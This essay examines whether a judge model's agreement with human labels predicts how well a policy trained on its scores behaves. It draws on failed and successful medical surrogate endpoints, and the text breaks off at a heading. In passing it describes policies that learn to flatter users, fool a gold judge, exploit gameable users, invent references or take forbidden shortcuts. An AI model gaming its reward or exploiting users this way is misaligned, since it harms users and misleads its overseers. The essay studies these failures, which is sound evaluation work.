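# Judge-human agreement as a surrogate for the alignment of the trained model

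## Judges, trained models and surrogate endpoints

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and behave as people intend. Much of this later training uses a second model, the *judge*, to grade the first one's answers. The judge may be a *reward model*, which developers train on human preferences to give each answer a single score, or an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions. The model that learns from the grades is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses actions.

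Developers usually pick a judge by its *agreement* with people, meaning how often or how closely its verdicts match human labels on a fixed set of answers. When the labels mark the better of two answers, agreement is measured as *accuracy*, the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order. Agreement is quick to measure, but developers want a policy that behaves well after training, and agreement is at best a predictor of that. Medical statisticians have long worked with such predictors, which they call surrogate endpoints, and have developed ways to test them.

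### How a judge trains a policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Someone has to specify the reward, which is easy when the goal is points in a video game and very hard when it is a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011.

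Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which follows OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers first teach a raw text predictor to answer questions by showing it good examples. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The fit normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer with score r₁ beats an answer with score r₂ with probability

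exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. With the reward model in hand, the developers start a loop:

1. The policy receives a prompt and generates one or more answers.
2. The judge scores or ranks the answers.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, so that answers the judge scored highly become more likely and the others less likely.
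4. The adjusted policy answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Most versions also penalise the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The algorithm then maximises the average score minus the drift multiplied by a weight β. The drift is measured by the KL divergence, a statistical distance between the two models' answer probabilities. The penalty is used because the score is only a proxy for quality, and optimising it too far leads to *overoptimisation*, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

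No human takes part in the loop, so people's opinions reach the policy only through the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model also does some or all of the labelling. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI, where a model picks the better of two answers using a written principle. RLAIF is attractive in large part because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, which can appear systematically in the policy.

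A judge can enter the process in four main ways.

- *Best-of-n* involves no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the judge scores highest.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which people or a judge have already marked the better answer. It widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse answer, with no separate reward model in the loop.
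- *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) learns from fresh answers. A second network predicts the reward to expect, and PPO reinforces whatever beats the prediction, in steps of limited size.
- *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) also learns from fresh answers, but it drops the second network and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt.

Suppose a judge scores four answers to the same prompt 1, 3, 3 and 5. GRPO subtracts the mean, 3, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.4. The policy moves towards the last answer and away from the first, and the two middle answers have no effect. If the judge had given all four answers a 3, the scores would have provided no training signal.

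### Why developers choose judges by agreement

The direct way to test a judge is to train a policy on its verdicts and see how the policy behaves. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the ultimate test of a reward model, but also "prohibitively expensive". When they ran it, the cost limited them to nine judges, and they gathered 12,190 human votes to compare the policies. Training also takes a lot of computing. According to Lambert, a single experimental run in research on large-scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips. Human ratings are so expensive that some researchers replace them with a model's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common set-up in which a large reward model, called a *gold judge*, is used in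 place of people.

Measuring agreement takes only a set of labelled answers and one pass of the judge over them. It can be done before a policy exists, and Kaufmann and colleagues list the ability to evaluate a reward model in isolation as one of the practical benefits of having one.

In a fairly typical case, *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) uses a judge to reward a small model, Qwen3-8B, for picking out the facts that bear on a criminal sentence. Three legal experts rated the small model's output on 200 cases from 1 to 10, and three candidate judges rated the same cases. Qwen3-32B came closest to the experts, ahead of GPT-4o, which may have been trained on less Chinese legal text. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B because it agreed with the experts and needed only modest computing power. They did not base this comparison on the policies that training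 with each candidate would have produced.

Judges used only for evaluation face similar tests before use. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of lying by AI agents, required a judge to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70 with human labels on each of two 30-item sets. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and a value of 1 is perfect agreement. The study also required that at most 15 per cent of the lies a judge reported be false alarms.

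*PromptOps* (2026) treats judge-human agreement as a central quality criterion for judges and calls it "human alignment", but limits the phrase to agreement on a specific task, as distinct from a model's behavioural or safety alignment. The shared word makes it easy to assume that a judge that is well aligned with humans will also produce a well-aligned policy, but that claim needs separate evidence.

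### Surrogate and true endpoints

In a clinical trial, an endpoint is the precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer their question. The *true endpoint* is the outcome that matters, such as death or stroke. A *surrogate endpoint* replaces it when the surrogate is quicker or cheaper to obtain. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a surrogate as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Investigators expect the surrogate to predict a benefit to the patient, but it is not itself that benefit.

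The familiar example is the use of blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that lowering a patient's blood pressure brings no immediate improvement that the patient would notice. But it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke, so a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure need only show that the drug lowers the pressure. This can make trials much shorter and smaller. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, gathered 18 trials that had counted strokes. The trials lasted between one and eight years on average, and the largest enrolled 17,354 people. By contrast, an example trial in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* took its main blood-pressure reading after two months.

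That trial could rely on blood pressure because earlier investigators had repeatedly measured both blood pressure and stroke. It cited an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in stroke. Regulators look for this kind of evidence. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls a surrogate validated when there is strong evidence that an *effect* on it predicts a clinical benefit. A correlation across patients is necessary but not sufficient. The standard proof is that some heart drugs suppressed a known warning sign of sudden death but raised mortality.

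The terms carry over to judges as follows.

| In medicine | In training with a judge |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Choice of judge |
| Surrogate endpoint (blood pressure) | The judge's agreement with humans |
| True endpoint (stroke) | Behaviour of the trained policy |
| Patient | Single answer |
| Trial comparing treatments | *Judge-swap experiment*: several policies, trained in the same way except for the judge |

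The analogy with clinical surrogate endpoints is imperfect in one respect. A doctor measures blood pressure in the patient, after the treatment has had time to act. Agreement is a property of the judge, and developers measure it before any policy has learned from that judge, so it is closer to a laboratory test on a drug than to a reading from a patient. Agreement can still be validated as a surrogate, by testing whether the change in agreement from replacing judge B with judge A predicts the change in the policy's behaviour.

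### Four kinds of validity claim

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) addresses a related question in the software industry. When a changed AI product scores better on an automatic evaluation, often by a judge, the company must decide whether it can release the change without an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. Schultzberg starts by distinguishing four claims that people may mean when they call an evaluation valid. The last column of the table below restates these claims for judges that train policies.

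| Level | Unit | Typical evidence | Claim about a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Model output | Judge–human agreement | Its verdicts on single answers match people's |
| Cross-system | Model | Benchmark against human preference | It ranks finished models as people do |
| Unit | User within one experiment | Joint measurement of surrogate and outcome | Within one experiment, the choice of judge affects the outcome only through the surrogate |
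| Trial | Intervention | Paired effects from many past interventions | Across judge swaps, gains in agreement predict gains in the policy's behaviour |

An agreement figure is evidence only for the output-level claim, not for any claim below it in the table. Agreement on individual outputs may not even predict how well a judge ranks whole models. Frick and colleagues compared judges with human votes on answers from 20 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a different grading prompt, had nearly the same accuracy on single pairs, at 65.7 and 65.3 per cent. But when the judges' verdicts were used to rank the 20 models, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.97 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude.

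The unit-level claim is about what happens within an experiment, so an agreement figure, which is measured without one, can't establish it. Establishing it wouldn't settle the trial-level claim either, because Schultzberg proves that each can hold without the other. Suppose that in a series of trials, treatment works only through the surrogate, but a higher surrogate helps in half the trials and harms in the other half. Every trial passes the unit-level test, yet knowing only that a new treatment raised the surrogate gives no indication of whether it was more likely to help or harm.

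High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will get even the sign of a single effect right. In an example of Schultzberg's, a judge recognises 90 per cent of good outputs and 95 per cent of bad ones. A product change raises the share of good outputs from 63 to 65 per cent, but the judge recognises only 87 per cent of good outputs in the new style, so its pass rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Its agreement with humans is nevertheless high, at about 92 per cent on the old outputs and 90 per cent on the new. The judge in this example only evaluates outputs. In training, the policy also changes in response to the judge's scores, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the judge's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance separately.

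The evidence that would justify choosing judges by agreement therefore has to come from comparisons between judges. Take judges A and B, and train one policy on each, from the same starting model, with the same prompts and the same algorithm. Let S be a judge's agreement with humans and Y its policy's result on the true endpoint, with higher values better. The quantity to estimate is

P(Y_A > Y_B | S_A − S_B = d), for d > 0.

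When judge A agrees with humans more than judge B does, by an amount d, there is some probability that the policy trained with A is the better aligned of the two. If that probability is one half for every d, agreement is useless for choosing between judges. If it is close to one even for small d, developers can skip most of the expensive comparisons. A value below one half would mean that the judge with higher agreement tends to produce the worse policy. There is no reason to expect the same probability in all cases. Schultzberg ties risks of this sort to a particular class of interventions, evaluation and outcome, so a probability estimated from reward models under DPO may not hold for prompted language models under GRPO.

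## Medical surrogates that failed and some that held

Doctors have several times adopted a treatment because it improved a surrogate, then learned from a later trial that it did nothing for patients or killed some of them. Other surrogates predict outcomes well enough that regulators approve drugs on them alone. The surrogates that failed had seemed plausible because they correlated with the outcome across patients and there was a sensible biological explanation for why improving them should help. Judge-human agreement seems plausible as a surrogate for the same two kinds of reason.

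### Treatments that improved the surrogate and harmed patients

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and these patients have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the irregular beats. The FDA approved them for patients with dangerous or severe rhythm disorders before anyone had tested whether suppression saved lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), a review of surrogates that misled.

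The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared the drugs with a placebo. Its investigators randomised only patients in whom the drugs could suppress the irregular beats, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, NEJM Journal Watch reported. Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from irregular rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, against 16 on placebo. Later results also showed more deaths with moricizine.

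Torcetrapib is a more recent case. Heart disease tends to be more common in people with high low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol and less common in people with high high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol. Torcetrapib lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol between LDL and HDL particles. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1 per cent and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But the trial ended early because major cardiovascular events were occurring at 1.25 times the rate in the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval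 1.09 to 1.44) and deaths at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19).

Bone density also failed as a surrogate for fracture risk in trials of sodium fluoride. Fluoride stimulates bone formation, and it was widely used to treat osteoporosis without FDA approval. Riggs and colleagues gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 postmenopausal women who already had fractured vertebrae, and followed them for four years. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent. But the women taking it had 163 new vertebral fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, against 24, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the trials and again found that fluoride increased bone density in the spine without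 reducing vertebral fractures. At higher doses, fractures elsewhere in the body increased.

The fourth case, the ACCORD trial, tested a target for the surrogate instead of a particular drug. Doctors monitor type 2 diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, a blood measurement that reflects average glucose over the previous months. *Effects of randomization to intensive glucose control on adverse events, cardiovascular disease* (2014) reports that the 10,251 participants had a median level of 8.1 per cent at entry. Half had a target below 6.0 per cent, which is normal for a healthy person, and the rest had a target between 7.0 and 7.9 per cent. The treatment improved the surrogate, with medians of 6.4 and 7.5 per cent after a year. But *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (2008) reports that 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a ratio of death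 rates of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was slightly better under intensive treatment, but the difference could have been due to chance.

ACCORD is the weakest evidence of the four because its confidence interval for deaths barely excludes no effect. In the follow-up, *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the difference in total deaths had disappeared, although cardiovascular deaths were still 20 per cent more frequent in the intensive group. CAST is much stronger evidence. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for the general pattern in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

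### Why the surrogates failed

Fleming and DeMets (1996) explain such failures with diagrams of the causal paths from the disease and the treatment to the patient's outcome. The diagrams show four situations, which *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reduces to three. The same three apply to judges. Fleming and DeMets admit that assigning a real failure to one of these situations involves guesswork, because nobody fully understands the biology even after the failure.

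**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** A measurement can correlate with a disease without contributing to its outcome. If irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are only a sign of how badly the muscle is damaged, a drug that suppresses them leaves the damage unchanged. Similarly, a judge's agreement with humans can improve without affecting the policy. If a developer improves a judge's verdicts on translations but trains the policy only on programming questions, the judge's overall agreement rises while the policy receives the same rewards as before.

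**The disease has other paths to the outcome.** The surrogate contributes to the outcome, but so do other things, so a treatment that acts only through the surrogate may bring less benefit than expected. In advanced colorectal cancer, adding leucovorin to the drug fluorouracil increased the share of patients with shrinking tumours from 11 to 23 per cent. Survival hardly changed, with a relative risk of 0.97 in a meta-analysis of almost 1,400 patients. Fleming and DeMets suggest several reasons, including that few tumours disappeared completely and that the shrinkage may not have lasted.

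A surrogate can also miss a benefit when a treatment works in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their immune cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon-gamma to restore the cells' ability to kill bacteria, and first planned a trial too short to measure anything else. They lengthened the trial before it began. The drug cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so after the shorter trial they would have discarded a treatment that worked.

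A judge can affect a policy in ways other than by ranking responses correctly. Under GRPO, for instance, tied scores provide no training signal, so a judge that spreads its scores more widely may train a better policy even if its agreement with humans stays the same. A developer who screens judges by agreement would miss this improvement.

**The treatment acts outside the pathway that the surrogate measures.** Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation, and the four trials support this view. The first two explanations account well for a missing benefit but not easily for extra deaths or fractures, which require the treatment itself to do some harm.

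The damage from fluoride is fairly well understood. Riggs and colleagues concluded that the treatment added mineral to bones but made them more brittle. Density also fell by 4 per cent in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone, so the large gain in the spine was a poor guide to the skeleton as a whole.

The torcetrapib evidence is more confusing. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among torcetrapib patients whose potassium had fallen by more than the median, which suggests that the hormone played a role. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than the others, the opposite of what we would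 expect if the rise in blood pressure had caused the deaths. The investigators also could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful, in which case any drug that improves cholesterol this way would carry the same risk.

In ACCORD, intensive treatment caused more episodes of low blood sugar that required assistance, and more patients gained over 10 kilograms. Both are plausible causes of harm, but researchers could not attribute the deaths to low blood sugar or to any particular drug. The mechanism behind the CAST deaths was also unknown when the final results appeared.

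A judge's equivalent of a side effect is a preference that the agreement test rarely covers. A new judge might agree with people more often than the old one and also give high scores to answers that flatter the user. If the test set contains little flattery, the agreement figure shows only the improvement, while the policy learns to flatter.

### Surrogates that held

HIV research produced both a failed surrogate and a successful one. The failed one was the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. Patients with fewer of these cells are closer to AIDS, so a drug that raises the count should delay AIDS. Fleming and DeMets report a review of 16 large trials. The CD4 count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight in which treatment did not.

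A better CD4 count was followed by a better outcome in 7 of 13 trials, and Fleming and DeMets compare predictions this accurate to a coin toss. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 patients, immediate treatment with the drug zidovudine kept CD4 counts higher than deferred treatment. After three years, 95 patients had died in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group.

*Viral load*, the amount of HIV in the blood, turned out to be a much better surrogate. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets were still wary of it, because the new protease inhibitors lowered it substantially but only for a short time. The FDA later analysed trials that had recorded both viral load and progression to AIDS or death. Larger and more lasting reductions in viral load went with less progression, and the agency accepted it as a basis for approving HIV drugs. There is also a good causal reason to expect it to work, since the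 virus causes the disease and most of an antiviral drug's benefit should come from reducing the amount of virus. The most favourable case for a surrogate, according to Fleming and DeMets, is when it lies on the only path from disease to outcome and the treatment's entire effect passes through it. They warn that even then, an effect on the surrogate that is too small or too brief can mislead.

Trust in LDL cholesterol as a surrogate comes mainly from statins, a class of drugs that includes simvastatin and atorvastatin. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 patients with heart disease, simvastatin reduced total cholesterol by 25 per cent and deaths from all causes by 30 per cent. Neeli and Rader, in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors*, write that statins revolutionised the prevention and treatment of heart disease, and that guidelines came to recommend ever lower LDL levels because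 these led to better outcomes.

Cholesterol had looked like a poor surrogate before that. Fleming and DeMets describe a meta-analysis of 50 earlier trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which included diets, hormones, fibrates and only one statin. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent and total mortality rose by 1 per cent.

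Torcetrapib shows how badly a prediction based on one drug class can fail for another. It lowered LDL cholesterol by about the same percentage as simvastatin lowered total cholesterol, though the comparison is rough because the torcetrapib patients were already taking a statin. Anyone applying the simvastatin result directly would have expected about 30 per cent fewer deaths, but the death rate in the torcetrapib trial was 58 per cent higher.

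The statin trials measured the total effect of statins on survival, including the benefit of lower cholesterol and anything else that statins do. This total is a good guide to the next statin, which will probably have similar side effects, but it gives no information about the side effects of a drug that lowers cholesterol by another mechanism. DeMets and colleagues therefore treat the validation of a surrogate as specific to a class of drugs, and warn that it may not extend even to another drug in the same class.

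Whether a surrogate holds can also depend on the details of a single treatment. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release form of fluoride, taken with calcium, increased spinal bone mass by about 5 per cent in each of four treatment cycles and cut spinal fractures by 70 to 80 per cent. Older forms of fluoride had also produced marked gains in bone mass, but with little or no effect on spinal fractures. If the result is right, a gain in bone mass does not show whether a form of fluoride prevents spinal fractures.

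In cancer research, too, surrogates have worked better in some settings than in others. DeMets and colleagues accept recurrence or death as a validated surrogate for survival in colon cancer patients who receive fluorouracil-based treatment after surgery. But MDedge describes a meta-analysis of 15 trials of immunotherapy after surgery, across several cancers, in which recurrence-free survival was not a strong surrogate. For advanced cancer, DeMets and colleagues cite 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block proteins restraining the immune response. The correlation between the effect on tumour shrinkage and the effect on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). They note that these drugs often have important long-term effects, which an early scan cannot show. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) argues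 for separate validation for each drug class and at each stage in a patient's sequence of treatments.

Blood pressure has held up better as a surrogate. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets trusted it for low-dose diuretics but suspected it would be misleading for calcium channel blockers, a newer class. By 2020 they and Psaty cited it as a validated surrogate for trials of hypertension drugs. Their earlier caution was reasonable given the evidence then, and it took many more trials measuring clinical outcomes to overcome that caution.

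### How often surrogates have strong evidence

Between 17 and 78 per cent of medical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024). Strong evidence for surrogates is much rarer than their use.

Surrogates have been best studied in cancer. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) searched for every analysis that had compared effects on a surrogate with effects on survival across trials, and found 65 correlations in 36 articles. Only 15 (23 per cent) were high, meaning at least 0.85. Another 16 were medium, and 34 were at or below 0.7.

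Even this count may make surrogates look more reliable than they are, because it covers only those that someone thought worth testing, and most of the analyses left out unpublished trials. Researchers tried to include them in five articles, but analysed only 352 of 684 eligible trials.

A newer review, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), examines 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer, a disease with an unusually large number of trials to test them on. It reports R², the share of the variation in treatment effects on survival that treatment effects on the surrogate explain. Only one of the 12, disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies), had consistently strong evidence, with a median R² of 0.92 in cancers that had not spread to distant organs. Once the cancer had spread, the median was 0.55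 for progression-free survival (the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies) and 0.33 for tumour response.

The evidence outside cancer is no better. A study reported by Emory University examined 37 surrogate markers that can support FDA approval of drugs for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published meta-analysis of the link to any clinical outcome, and few of the others had strong evidence. In England, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) reviewed 37 possible surrogates in selected appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service should fund. The appraisals gave an explicit measure of association for only six.

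Surrogate endpoints have become more common in cancer drug approvals despite weak evidence for them. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study of 385 US approvals of cancer drugs. Overall survival was the main endpoint for 40 per cent of approvals in 2006–2010 and 18.7 per cent in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share that relied on tumour response rose from 10 to 42.6 per cent, although tumour response correlates less strongly with overall survival than progression-free survival does.

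### Where the medical analogy is weak

Validation should be much easier for judges than for drugs. ILLUMINATE needed 15,067 patients, and researchers could not ethically repeat it now that they know the result. A developer can train a second policy with a different judge whenever the computing budget allows, and a bad policy harms no users if the developer discards it before release. The comparison is also cleaner, because the developer can use each judge to train an identical copy of one starting model, while a drug trial has to compare groups of different people. These experiments are expensive for AI research but much cheaper than a large clinical trial.

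The other big difference is that training pushes the policy towards a higher score, while a patient's body is not optimised to produce a good blood test. This leads to overoptimisation and makes agreement harder to trust, because training selects for answers that the judge overrates rather than producing them by accident, as a drug produces side effects.

A rare error can therefore matter more than a common one. A judge might be right about 99 per cent of the answers in a test set, while the remaining 1 per cent all contain invented references, which it scores very highly as careful scholarship. A policy that learns to invent references can put them in every answer. The same judge would then be wrong almost all the time, although its agreement on the original test set would still be 99 per cent.

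ACCORD is probably the closest medical parallel, because the doctors in that trial adjusted treatment until a measurement approached its target. But they chose among a limited set of drugs, and they could see when a patient was unwell. An automated training run makes many small changes to the policy, guided by the judge's score, and may include no check on anything else. As an inexpensive safeguard, developers can collect human labels on answers from the *trained* policy and measure the judge's agreement again.

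## Choosing the outcome that agreement is supposed to predict

CAST counted deaths, an outcome that everyone agrees matters. There is no equally obvious outcome to measure in a trained policy. An aligned model could be one that tells the truth, refuses to help with crimes, follows instructions or leaves its users better off, and a policy can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. A developer therefore has to choose how to measure alignment before testing whether judge-human agreement predicts it.

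OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three broad approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour. Fixed tests suit a judge-swap experiment best because they give every policy the same prompts. The experimenter still has to decide what to score and who does the scoring.

### Four candidate outcomes

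| Outcome | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human votes | Which policy's answers people prefer | Errors that voters can't spot, harm that comes later |
| Gold judge's score | Which answers a stronger model prefers | The gold judge's own errors |
| Capability benchmarks | Whether the policy solves problems with known answers | What the policy does with its abilities |
| Behavioural tests | How often the policy lies, flatters, cheats or helps with harm | Failures without a test, behaviour that differs outside tests |

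In a blind vote, people compare answers from two policies without knowing which judge trained which. This evaluates the policies without relying on any judge, which is why Frick and colleagues paid for votes on their retrained models. The drawback is that it can take many votes to separate similar policies. If people prefer policy A's answers 52 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,400 votes to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, the difference between A's result and a tie, and a study of ten judges has 45 pairs of policies to compare.

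A gold judge can make the same comparisons cheaply overnight. But it is a model with its own weaknesses, and in an experiment that swapped language-model judges, policies learned to fool the gold judge.

Capability benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems, avoid both troubles because the right answers are known. If the policy's job is to solve mathematics problems, a benchmark of fresh problems may simply be the true endpoint. As a stand-in for good behaviour it does badly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small chat models with GRPO to win the approval of simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded advice that pleased them now and would hurt them later. The researchers then measured how much more each model exploited those users than the others. They did this in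 three settings, and the correlation between a model's general capability and its exploitation changed sign:

- In a therapy setting it was −0.63, so more capable models behaved better.
- When users asked a general chatbot whether to take up a harmful habit, it was +0.90.
- In conversations about politics, where the exploit was to echo the user's ideology, it was +0.76.

Eleven models is a small sample, and the study compared different starting models under one judge, whereas a judge-swap experiment compares different judges on one starting model. Still, a developer who used capability as the outcome would have gotten the direction wrong in two of the three settings.

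A behavioural test measures the policy's conduct directly. To test for sycophancy, testers can ask the policy the same question as users with opposite opinions and check whether the answer changes to match the user's opinion. For cheating, they plant a forbidden shortcut in a programming task and count the runs in which the policy takes it. For harmful compliance, they count the dangerous requests that the policy fulfils, but they also need to measure helpfulness, because a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Deception is the hardest of these to test, because testers have to know what information the policy had or what it did, as well as what it said.

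Tests of this kind are narrow, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. Eshuijs and colleagues checked whether scores on existing safety benchmarks predicted which models would exploit users after training, and found that most did not. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) had a correlation of at most 0.21 with exploitation in any setting. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark predicted less exploitation when the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear, with a correlation of −0.87 for the advice chatbot, but not in the therapy setting, where the prompt described the user's weaknesses outright. Eshuijs and colleagues also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that most safety benchmarks mainly capture capability. A test with "safety" in its name may therefore mainly measure capability, which is worth checking before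 making it the endpoint.

### When the evaluator shares the judge's errors

A model, rather than a person, usually scores behavioural tests. The evaluator's errors therefore become part of the outcome, as they do when a gold judge provides the score.

Evaluator errors are fairly harmless when they occur at the same rates for both policies being compared. An evaluator's sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. Schultzberg shows that if both are the same for the two policies, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. An evaluator with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95 shrinks every difference to 85 per cent of its true size, but the better policy still scores higher.

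The trouble starts when the evaluator is more accurate on one policy's answers than on the other's. Let p be the true share of good answers from the new policy, and let ΔSe and ΔSp be the changes in the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity when it moves from the old policy's answers to the new one's. Then

reported gain = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gain + ΔSe × p − ΔSp × (1 − p).

In Schultzberg's example of a real gain that shows up as a loss, the true gain is 2.0 points, p is 65 per cent and sensitivity falls by three points, so the reported gain is

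0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points.

A loss of sensitivity of only 2.6 points would cancel the gain. Running more prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the error is systematic.

Judge-swap experiments are prone to such differences, because each policy learns to give answers that its own judge overrates. Suppose policies A and B both give good answers 60 per cent of the time. Policy A learned to sound confident because its judge overrates bad answers written in a confident tone, and the evaluator overrates them too. The evaluator passes 90 per cent of good answers from either policy, but it also passes 25 per cent of A's bad answers and only 5 per cent of B's. It therefore passes 64 per cent of A's answers and 56 per cent of B's, so A scores eight points higher even though both policies give good answers equally often.

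Shared errors also distort the relationship between agreement and outcome, and the effect is worst in synthetic experiments, where one gold judge supplies both the labels for measuring agreement and the scores for the finished policies. For judge j, let qⱼ be how well it tracks real quality and eⱼ how far it shares the gold judge's errors. Its agreement with the gold judge is then roughly qⱼ + eⱼ. Its policy's score is roughly b·qⱼ + c·eⱼ, where b and c say how strongly each trait passes into the policy's score. If q and e vary independently across judges, the covariance of agreement and outcome is

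b · Var(q) + c · Var(e).

The second term remains even if b is zero, meaning that a judge that tracks quality better does not improve the policy. Agreement would then appear to predict the outcome only because judges that resemble the gold judge produce policies that the gold judge rates highly.

Using human labels to measure agreement removes only part of the problem if the judges that agree most with people also resemble the evaluator most. That could easily happen when the candidates range from small models to large ones and the evaluator is another large one, or when a judge and the evaluator come from the same model family. A model can also favour text like its own, which Schultzberg names as one documented cause of unequal judging.

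The minimum precaution is to use one model to judge during training and a different one to score the results. Eshuijs and colleagues trained on verdicts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored the results with GPT-4.1-mini to avoid this circularity, and validated those scores against three human annotators. The human check matters because models from two companies can learn the same biases from similar text. Schultzberg recommends human-labelled samples from *both* arms, so that the developer can estimate or bound the difference in the judge's accuracy between them. With the error rates in Schultzberg's example, estimating a difference in sensitivity to within three percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 870 good answers from each policy, which means labelling about 1,350 answers from each.

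### Human approval is also a surrogate

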